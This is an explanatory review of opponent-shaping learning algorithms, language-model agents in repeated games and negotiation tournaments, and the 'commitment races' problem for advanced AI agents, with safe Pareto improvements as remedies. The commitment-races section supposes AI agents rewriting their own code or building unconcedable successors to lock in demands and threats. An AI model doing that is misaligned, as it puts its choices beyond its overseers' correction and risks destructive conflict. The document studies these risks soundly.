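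A more direct idea is to correct the false prediction. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, looked for a pair of update rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ in which each agent correctly predicts what the other will do:

$$f_1 = -\alpha\nabla_1 L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha\nabla_2 L^2(\theta^1 + f_1, \theta^2).$$

Willi and colleagues trained two neural networks to make both equations hold as closely as possible. They proved that agents with consistent predictions can still miss the points where ordinary learners stop, although researchers had suspected that the false prediction caused LOLA's arrogance. At $\alpha = 0.1$, their formulas for the tandem game give a stopping point of about 1.17 and a joint loss of 0.4, so correct predictions remove only a little over half of the loss.

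The remaining loss comes from how each agent expects the other to react. At 1.17, each agent correctly predicts that the other will stay there. But each also predicts that if it eased off by one unit, the other would push 0.15 units harder, so neither eases off.

Consistent predictions helped more in other games. In Chicken with a high look-ahead rate, COLA agents swerved, while SOS agents and agents using the simplified LOLA update crashed. Letcher and colleagues had guaranteed good behaviour from SOS only for small enough learning rates. An exact version of LOLA, which does not use the small-step approximation, also swerved, even though it makes the same false assumption about the other agent. Some crashes therefore come from the approximation rather than from the attempt to lead.

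### Why two shapers can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Foerster and colleagues developed LOLA to get learning agents to cooperate, and it does so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They trained 50 pairs of ordinary learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while the LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81 percent of the LOLA agents ended up playing Tit for Tat.

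A LOLA agent in this game can steer the other toward cooperation by cooperating more often after the other cooperates than after it defects. This makes cooperation worthwhile for the other agent. If both do it, both learn to cooperate, so each agent's steering succeeds. In the tandem game, an agent can make the other push less only by pushing harder itself, so the two agents' efforts work against each other.

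Raising the look-ahead rate increases the agents' losses in the tandem game but helps them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Willi and colleagues found that at low rates, every method they tried, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At high rates, LOLA agents learned Tit for Tat and COLA agents learned a noisier version of it. Shaping has to be strong enough in this game to overcome the temptation to defect.

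Foerster and colleagues also tested whether an agent could gain by anticipating LOLA. A "second-order" agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that another LOLA agent would have averaged in its place. This tested only one way of exploiting LOLA, and later work found a better one.

LOLA agents cooperated less when they knew less about each other. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins on a grid, an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that could see each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80 percent of the time. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate those parameters from the other's play. An agent that ignored colour would pick up its own colour 50 percent of the time.

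### Shaping over many steps

LOLA considers only the other agent's next update. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to shape the other agent's learning over many updates. Their method, M-FOS, treats each match as a single move in a larger game. After every match, the other agent updates its strategy and M-FOS chooses its own strategy for the next match. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequences of strategies earn the most over 100 updates, so it doesn't need to assume how the other agent learns.

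Against an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14, which is less than the −2 the learner could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played Tit for Tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between a strategy close to extortion and plain defection. The learner adapted too slowly to protect itself. Against an opponent that always found the best response, M-FOS learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

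Lu and colleagues also ran the methods against each other in a version of Chicken where each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. The table shows the break-even formula applied to the methods' scores, with shapers as leaders and ordinary learners as followers.

| Game and shaper | LF | FF | FL | LL | Shaping pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
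| Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA | −1.30 | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.09 | At any share of shapers |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS | −0.51 | −1.98 | −2.14 | −1.01 | At any share of shapers |
| Chicken, LOLA | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.97 | −85.96 | Below 1% |
| Chicken, M-FOS | 0.97 | 0.00 | −1.03 | −0.01 | At any share of shapers |

Two LOLA agents in Chicken averaged −85.96, so they must have crashed in about 86 percent of rounds. From most starting points, LOLA goes straight with high probability after a single update, to make the other agent swerve. This works against an ordinary learner but gains only about 1 point a round, while a clash with another LOLA agent loses about 85 points more than giving way would. LOLA is therefore worth using only if at most about one opponent in a hundred also uses it. Unlike Littman and Stone's scores, these cover the whole period of learning, so they include what shapers give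 up while the other side is still adapting.

M-FOS avoided the crash in the same game with the same payoffs, so two shapers don't have to crash in Chicken. M-FOS makes no false assumption about its partner, but its training also differed. The agents trained first with ordinary learners only, then increasingly with each other, until every match was against another M-FOS agent, so they had learned to deal with each other before Lu and colleagues scored them. Two M-FOS agents from separate training runs might do worse. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, separately trained agents that anticipated each other's learning failed to coordinate in unequal games.

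When the two kinds of shaper met in Chicken, the one that committed earlier won. M-FOS normally started from a random strategy, and LOLA was already heading straight after one update, so M-FOS swerved and averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its starting strategy, it won, averaging 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

Results between different shapers also varied with the training method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an M-FOS agent trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations, exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 while LOLA averaged −2.09. When Lu and colleagues instead trained M-FOS with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the two agents cooperated almost fully, averaging −1.03 and −1.02.

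### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) aims to explain why LOLA agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It compares naive agents, which update after each batch of matches, with "meta agents", which see a long series of matches before updating. The meta agents' learning rule credits each action for its effect on the other agent's later updates as well as on the present match.

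Their explanation is that a shaper paired with an ordinary learner does best by extorting it, which involves rewarding it for cooperating. When two such shapers meet, each rewards the other for cooperating, so both learn to cooperate more. Agents need to train with a mixture of ordinary learners and other shapers, because they learn extortion against the ordinary learners, and training against other shapers then turns that extortion into cooperation.

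In the earlier result, two extortioners ended up in mutual defection because their strategies were fixed, so neither could respond to the other's incentives. A learning extortioner both applies pressure and responds to it. Since the best response to extortion is to cooperate, two learning extortioners can move each other away from mutual defection.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested the idea without separate naive and meta agents. They used neural networks that take in the whole history of a 100-round match, and so can adapt during the match without changing their parameters. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. Under these conditions, two different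 learning algorithms led to cooperation.

To find out why, the researchers built up the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy and move to a best response within a single match.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more during a match, and further training strengthened the change until both were largely cooperative.

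The mixture of partners matters. Agents that trained only with another learning agent ended in mutual defection. So did agents that met the full mixture but received a description of the opponent at the start of each match. These agents had no need to adapt during play, so opponents could not extort them by exploiting that adaptation.

These comparisons are stronger evidence than the contrast between LOLA and M-FOS, because Weis and colleagues kept the game the same and changed the training conditions. But the experiments focus on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where giving in to an extortioner means cooperating. In Chicken, it means accepting the worse role, so the same pressure might not lead to a good outcome for both. The adaptability that makes cooperation possible also hurt the frozen agent in the second stage, which adapted to its partner and lost most of the gain.

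### Language models as shapers

Researchers have recently begun to apply shaping to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning led the models it studied to play greedily in every social dilemma it tested. It instead trains models with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs less computation than LOLA. When an agent has recently done worse than expected, the method makes it less likely to take actions that would benefit the other player, so the agent learns a form of retaliation.

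*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can steer another's training. It used two copies of a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it, which chose each action by answering with a single word. One copy, the ordinary learner, saw only the last round and updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after the learner had updated five times, so it could learn from how its play affected the learner's training.

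| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner kept cooperating while the shaper defected in almost every round, so the partner earned far less than the payoff of 1 it would have got from mutual defection. A large part of the shaper's success therefore came from the partner's failure to find a best response. In Stag Hunt, a game like Assurance, shaping helped both players. When two ordinary learners played it, 90 percent of the runs settled on the worse outcome.

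The shaper saw more of the past play, but that alone doesn't explain these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of earlier rounds, it couldn't shape its partner. The shaper also did well against partners that started out more or less cooperative. The researchers note that they tested only one small model, and that agents able to negotiate in ordinary language might influence each other quite differently.

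Each shaper played only against an ordinary learner, so the results supply three of the four payoffs in the break-even formula, but not what two shapers earn against each other. That payoff matters most in Chicken, where the shaper won by sharply reducing how often it swerved early in training. If two shapers both did this, they would crash into each other. It remains untested whether they would keep crashing, as LOLA agents did, or learn to avoid it, as M-FOS agents did.

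## Do language-model agents insist on their own terms when they meet?

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their language models on the games they played. A model without such training relies on its general training and the instructions in its prompt. Experiments have found that these models often insist on their own terms, sometimes plainly against their own interest.

### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

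In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten-round matches of Battle of the Sexes. The models were GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, all now several generations out of date. A player got 10 points if both chose its favourite option, 7 if both chose the other's favourite, and 0 if their choices differed. The prompt explained the rules in words, labelled the options neutrally as F and J, and listed the earlier rounds. Each model answered with the letter of its choice.

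People often settle into taking turns in this game, so the researchers also wrote a simple program that alternates between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so the two matched only half the time. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 points and the program 35, whereas taking turns in step would have given each of them 85. GPT-4 chose its favourite just as consistently when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the units or the story around the game.

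Insisting makes sense against a follower, which would give way and leave GPT-4 with 10 a round. Suppose two followers average 8.5 each, either by taking turns or by settling on one option at random. By the break-even formula, insisting then earns more than following if fewer than 1.5/(1.5 + 7), or 18 percent, of opponents also insist. But the alternating partner never gives way. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast this partner's next move, it got the pattern right from round 5 when it was playing and from round 3 when it was only watching. Since GPT-4 could predict that its partner would not adapt, its insistence looks more like an error than a strategy.

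A small change to the prompt largely fixed the problem. When GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began taking turns from round 5. Assuming it insisted on its preferred option until then, it would have scored 71 points instead of 50. GPT-4 also played 195 people who weren't told whether their partner was human. Those who faced the version that predicted first coordinated with it more often and scored higher. Many newer models reason in writing before they answer, so GPT-4's one-letter choices may be a poor guide to how those models play.

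But reasoning doesn't help in every game. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less, and groups with more of them gained less in repeated play. The games probably explain the difference. A player who thinks ahead in Battle of the Sexes sees that it does better by matching its partner, but in a public goods game, where everyone shares what each player contributes, the same thinking leads a selfish player to contribute nothing.

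### Newer models and messages

*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested four models from 2024 in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. In the first round, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B agents tended to choose opposite options, most likely because each picked its own favourite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents matched more often from the start and coordinated almost perfectly by the end. By then, GPT-4o agents coordinated moderately well, Mistral Large agents were still somewhat misaligned, and Llama 3.1 agents remained largely uncoordinated.

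*FAIRGAME* gives its results for one model at a time, and two copies of a model may match because they break the tie in the same way. Claude's result therefore doesn't have to mean that it was readier to give way. Agents from different companies may not break ties alike. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which includes Chicken among its games, concludes that models from different providers and generations have become alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate. A model that expects its partner to take turns could therefore meet one that never does.

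Messages don't reliably prevent a mismatch. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared GPT-4o and Llama 4 agents with and without messages, in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. The results varied widely by model and language. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages, especially in single-round games. GPT-4o agents went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination over ten rounds without messages. The researchers ran fewer matches of this game than of the others to reduce computing costs, so small differences may not mean much.

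*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) is more positive about messages. Its agents sent each other one short sentence before each round and didn't have to do what they said. But stable play can still be unfair, because play is also stable when one agent always gives in.

In Chicken, the context in which the game is presented can affect play as much as the payoffs do. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), an early test, set several games in contexts such as business and international relations. One was Snowdrift, which has the same structure as Chicken. GPT-3.5 changed its play when the context changed, but not when the game changed within the same context. So it can't have been leading as Bully does, because Bully chooses its action from the payoffs. GPT-4 responded more to the game, but seemed to sort games into strong and weak social dilemmas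 instead of responding to the features of each one.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses Chicken to help people choose between models. It measures how willing a model is to escalate or concede as the risk of mutual loss grows. The measure is useful only to someone who knows roughly which opponents the agent will meet.

All these games appear in textbooks, and a model may recall how players usually behave in them instead of working out what to do. Neutral labels such as F and J hide a game's name, but a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs.

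### A tournament of prompted negotiators

Negotiation over prices and contracts is further from the textbook games, and a competition in early 2025 produced far more data on it than any of the experiments above. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents. The final round had 197 entries, and every agent negotiated with every other in three exercises: the sale of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including those from a preliminary round about a used table.

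GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on dominance (how strongly the prompt told the agent to be firm and push its own interests) and on warmth (how strongly it told the agent to be friendly and understanding). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts and mostly agreed with its ratings.

The table shows the researchers' estimates of how much more an agent scoring 100 on a trait would earn than one scoring 0, if both had the same score on the other trait. The figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

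| Exercise | Average earnings | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, dollars | 28 | +6 | +8 | +6 | (−2) |
| Job contract, points | 1,634 | (+52) | +56 | +223 | −66 |
| Rental contract, points | 1,900 | (−33) | (+20) | +452 | −179 |

Dominance helped most with the chair, where the agents bargained only over price. It made little or no difference in the two contracts, where both sides could gain by trading one issue against another. When warm agents reached a deal on the contracts, they got slightly worse terms, but they reached deals more often, which outweighed the worse terms. Both traits had small effects compared with everything else that differed between negotiations, and together they account for about 0.2 percent of the variation in what agents earned from the chair.

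Agents often failed to agree, reaching a deal in 68 percent of the chair negotiations, 69 percent of the job negotiations and 63 percent of the rental negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominant agents tended to create impasses, and Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports the same. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of warmth. An agent's own dominance had no significant effect on whether it reached a deal in any of the four exercises, although deals in the table negotiations were less common when the counterpart was more dominant. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended in an impasse.

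Vaccaro and colleagues report no deal rate or earnings for pairs of dominant agents in the competition, but they did fit a model that includes both agents' scores. For the chair, raising an agent's own dominance from 0 to 100 adds about $6 to its earnings, and the same change in its counterpart subtracts about $5. By this estimate, two fully dominant agents would each earn about as much as two agents with no dominance. But the model adds the two effects, so dominance is worth the same in it against every counterpart. It can't show whether two dominant agents clash, or how common dominant agents must be before insisting stops paying. The researchers have promised to release the transcripts and results, so others could compare the pairs directly.

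Some agents insisted on terms that no sensible counterpart would accept. The buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could return the chair to the shop for $40, so any price in between left both better off. One seller, "The Art of the Deal", which had a dominance score of 100, turned down $120 and refused to go below $140, so the buyer left. Selling at $120 would have earned the seller $80 more than returning the chair. A Bully would have asked for just under $120, the most that a best-responding buyer would accept.

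Another seller, "Loser", had a dominance score of 0, and its whole prompt was an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible. It demanded $200 throughout and also ended without a deal. The score measures what a prompt asks for, which may differ from how stubbornly the agent plays. A high demand could also succeed because the buyer made a mistake. "Therapist 2.0", which scored high on both traits, sold the chair with a small cushion for $126 to a buyer who could have paid $120 at the shop.

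How much an agent can demand also depends on what its counterpart can get elsewhere. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even with a cold or disrespectful counterpart.

Many participants seem to have expected insistence to earn them more. The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents more dominant and less warm, on average, after seeing their results from the preliminary round. Yet in that round warmth had raised earnings, and dominance had made no clear difference.

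This is the closest test so far of whether insisting helps an agent among language-model agents with varied strategies, but it mainly compares strategies that people wrote. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and each prompt told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow the participant's advice. The negotiations were also one-off, so agents couldn't build a reputation for stubbornness or benefit later from a concession they had forced.

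### More capable models, and a nuclear crisis

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or agreed on a budget. Joint gains rose as agents became more capable, and stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. This pattern fits a strong leader facing a weak follower. The results are weaker evidence about two equally strong agents with incompatible demands, because an overall rise in joint gains could hide bad results for particular pairs.

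In some markets, language models may insist too little on their own terms. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, even though other players often rejected them. The language models traded more cautiously and did about as well as people. A rejection probably does less harm when a player has other partners to trade with than when it has only one.

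Models of the same period have been far less accommodating in other roles. In the simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. They rarely launched strategic nuclear attacks.

The role may explain much of this, since the histories and novels that models learn from contain many leaders who refuse to back down. *Agentic markets* points out that the performance of language-model agents depends strongly on the prompt and the setting. The simulations therefore show what these models do when cast as rivals in a nuclear crisis, but they are weak evidence of how the models would bargain over a contract.

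Payne found that the models' threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, as we would expect when neither side is willing to follow. Conflict also came sooner when both sides were highly credible. Similarly, in Abreu and Gul's model, neither player concedes at the start if both are equally likely to be obstinate.

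## Could advanced AI agents be caught in incompatible commitments, and what could prevent it?

A language-model agent that insists on its own terms can still back down later. More capable AI agents might be able to remove that option by changing their own code or by building a successor that can't make concessions. If two of them commit to incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done, they begin in a conflict that neither can end.

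The idea that bargainers can gain by giving up the freedom to back down is much older than AI. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls coming up with it as a graduate student and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

### The argument for a race

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI agents could end up racing to bind themselves if they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, because by then giving in has the better consequences. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". They lead if they commit first and follow if the other side already has, so each wants to commit as early as possible. In Chicken,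 the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

Which agent commits first depends on what the agents know, not on when they act. An agent comes second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. Agents that can predict each other might therefore race to commit before they have met. Each also has a reason to stop thinking early, because further thought might reveal a commitment by the other that it would then give in to.

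Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that foresee all this and commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. Years later they meet and find that they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as in the Bach or Stravinsky example. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

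Suppose two AIs are dividing 12 units of a resource, of which the second can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives them 6 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 8 of a possible 12 and the second 4 of a possible 6. If each has adopted the standard that favours it, they demand 8 and 6, which is 2 more than are available. Each treats the other's demand as bullying and has committed itself to punishing it.

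The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a simpler case in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. If they committed at random times within a year and verification took a week, then about 4 percent of the time both would commit before either could verify the other's commitment. But agents in a race would both commit as soon as they could, which makes incompatible commitments much more likely.

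### How far the repeated game carries over

As in the tournaments, whether an agent gains by committing depends on how many others commit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or refrain. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war.

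| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country that demands gains 1 point if the other refrains and loses 3 points if the other also demands. By the break-even formula, committing to a demand is worthwhile as long as fewer than 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent, of counterparts do the same. If each country demands a quarter of the time, both average 0.75 points.

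As in the Hawk–Dove game, a costlier fight makes committing less attractive. If war paid −99 instead of −3, the break-even share would be 1 percent. Countries that each demanded 1 percent of the time would go to war once in 10,000 cases and average 0.99, which is better than before. So agents won't necessarily do badly just because a clash would be terrible. But they would have much less room for error. If each country misjudged the other and demanded 10 percent of the time, their average would fall to 0.

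In a repeated game, players can correct the mistake of making incompatible commitments. Two copies of S++ stop insisting as their payoffs fall, and in an evolving population Bullies stop spreading once they meet each other too often. But an agent that has bound itself permanently can't change course after a clash, and if the clash is destructive enough, others may not get the chance to learn from it.

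Binding commitments can also remove one disadvantage of leading. In a repeated game, Bully earns little until its opponent adapts. But an AI that can read the leader's code might give way before the first round, so the leader could benefit from its commitment immediately.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses Kokotajlo's argument, points out that this kind of transparency could make races better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely may notice the rival building a doomsday device, and so avoid binding itself at the same time. But a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if others can see it happen.

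### Why a race might not happen

A commitment works only if the other side sees and believes it. Carrying out a threat that has already failed usually leaves the threatener worse off. In an example from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a threatener gets 5 if the target gives in, but loses 2 if it carries out the threat after the target refuses. A target that expects the threatener to act in its own interest will refuse.

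Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make its threat credible by altering its code, while people can't bind themselves for life at will. But the other side still has to check that the code it reads controls what the AI does. The 2020 agenda describes two robots that play by pressing buttons, and either robot might press a different button from the one its program chose.

Present agents often fail to do even what they intend. *CooperBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can work together, found that they struggle to honour commitments even when they tell each other their plans. Outside enforcement might help, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests ways for language-model agents to negotiate and carry out contracts. The objection that agents can't make credible commitments is therefore strong for present agents, but it will weaken if developers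 make agents more reliable and easier to verify. Those improvements would also make honest agreements easier, so they aren't only a danger.

Another objection is that a careful agent can refuse to reward commitments made to exploit it. If others know that it will refuse, they gain nothing by committing first. This is a good defence against an agent that checks before it commits, but refusing an agent that has already bound itself brings about the clash. The refusal is also a commitment, so it deters others only if they learn of it before they commit. The two sides must also agree on which demands are exploitative, and Kokotajlo's two AIs do not.

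Refusing only some of the time would limit the damage. Suppose the AI considers 6 units a fair share for the other side, but the other side demands 8, and both get nothing if they disagree. If the AI accepts with a probability just under 75 percent, the other side expects slightly less than 6 units, so it gains nothing by asking for more than 6. The two still reach a deal almost three quarters of the time.

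Foreseeing the danger of a race to commit may not be enough to make advanced agents wait. Kokotajlo accepts that they would do better collectively by learning more before committing, but each gains individually by committing before the others. An agent may therefore bind itself while it is less wise than it will later become. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the solution might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

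People seldom carry out terrible threats or fight very damaging battles, which is somewhat reassuring, but Kokotajlo doubts that this will hold for AI. People usually resist a bully partly because giving in would invite more bullying. An AI might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit its weakness, and some AI bullies might be harder to retaliate against than people are. Kokotajlo presented these claims as weakly held and was not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but later added a note calling the races one of the most important things to think about.

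### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Binding commitments can also help agents cooperate, if each can make its commitment depend on the other's. In a program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs), and the players cooperate even if they meet only once.

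The program is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's text would make it defect. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces the comparison with a simulation. With a small probability, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting action. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because sooner or later one of the simulated copies cooperates without starting another simulation. The effect is much like playing Tit for Tat within a single round.

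These programs work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that players who can read each other's code may still clash if they want different outcomes. In its example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting for the people they work for, and both sides get 0 if the assistants choose different slots.

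| Meeting time | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each player thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives way to a program that never changes. Each player's best reply is then to submit a program that never changes. If both do this, the first program always chooses slot 1, the second always chooses slot 2, and the meeting doesn't happen. This can happen even when the programs are readable, because neither player can read the other's program before submitting its own.

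*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split. This avoids a clash only if both sides calculate the same split. An agent could also promise to withdraw its demand if it discovers that the other side has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents may decide against this, because the other side could demand more if it expected the withdrawal.

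### Keeping the demands but avoiding the war

Oesterheld and Conitzer found a way to reduce the cost of a clash without settling who should give way. In their example, each country leaves the decision to a representative. The representatives could also make their demands without raising an army. Two conflicting demands would then do no harm, and each country would get 1. Normally neither representative would do this, because an armed rival could invade. But the countries can give both of them the same conditional instructions:

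- Don't raise an army, and choose only whether to demand the desert or refrain.
- Treat two conflicting demands as if they were as bad as a war, with a payoff of −3.
- If the other country hasn't given equivalent instructions, send the army and demand the desert.

The representatives now face a game with the same payoffs as the original, so they should play it the same way. Whenever the countries would have gone to war, they now get 1 each instead of −3, and their payoffs from every other outcome are unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves neither country worse off however the representatives play. The countries don't need to agree on how likely war is or what a fair division would be. If each representative demands with probability 1/4, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

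It matters that the representatives keep treating a clash as a disaster. Suppose the countries can only replace war with a milder conflict that has a payoff of −1. The table compares the results when the representatives keep acting as if the payoff from a clash were −3 and when they adjust to the true payoff. In each case, a representative demands with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between demanding and refraining, given the clash payoff they act on.

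| True payoff from a clash | Payoff the representatives act on | How often each demands | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| −1 | −3 | 25% | 0.875 |
| −1 | −1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 25% | 1 |

Making conflict milder helps if demands stay the same. If the representatives respond by demanding twice as often, they clash four times as often, and both countries end up worse off than with the original war.

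Many real conflicts have no harmless version, so researchers have looked for ways to create one. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* describes a simulated war. Suppose two countries are fighting over territory worth 10, the stronger one has a 60 percent chance of winning, and war lowers each side's payoff by 3. The stronger country can expect 3 from fighting and the weaker one 1. If a simulator that both trust picks the winner with the same odds, they can expect 6 and 4. The method still needs a binding commitment, because the loser must hand over the territory.

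To deflect threats, an agent could adopt a surrogate goal, something it doesn't otherwise value but will make concessions to protect. If the surrogate goal is slightly easier to threaten than the agent's real goals, a threatener should prefer to target it. Carrying out the threat then wouldn't harm anything the agent originally cared about.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a method that works even in a version of Chicken with no harmless alternative to the crash. A crash pays each driver −9, and two drivers who swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average, but two drivers who both expect to get 5 would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have them do the following:

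1. Both drivers agree that, on the road, they will play a safe outcome with a total payoff of 6.
2. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together.
3. They make payments so that each ends up with what those choices would have paid in the original game.

If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, a total of −18. The safe outcome paid them a total of 6, so they give 24 to an outsider. Daring is therefore as risky for the drivers as before, but the money goes to the outsider instead of being lost in a crash.

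The drivers can sell the right to this money in advance. An outsider who expects each of them to dare one time in six would value it at 24 × 1/36, or ⅔. The sale raises the drivers' expected total from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game can pay. They must not see the price before they play, since it could change what they expect of each other. The scheme also assumes that they can pay each other and the outsider any amount without loss, which would be hard to arrange if a crash meant a real war.

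### When agents would agree to such an improvement

An agent might refuse an outcome that is better for everyone because it fears that agreeing would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues examine this with programs that can renegotiate. Such a program first works out what the players' original programs would do against each other. If they would clash and both players propose the same better outcome, it plays its part of that outcome. Otherwise it acts as the original program would have. A player loses nothing by adding this step, provided it is certain that others won't treat it more harshly for being willing to renegotiate.

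The players might still disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues have each program offer a set of outcomes, which can depend on what the other program offers. In the meeting example, a player who concedes completely gets 1. Slot 3 also gives each player 1, so offering it as a fallback doesn't reward the other player for refusing to concede. Under the researchers' assumptions, each player does at least as well by including such a fallback, and if both include it, neither gets less than 1. The fallback can't guarantee more than 1, because the players may still disagree about who should get 3.

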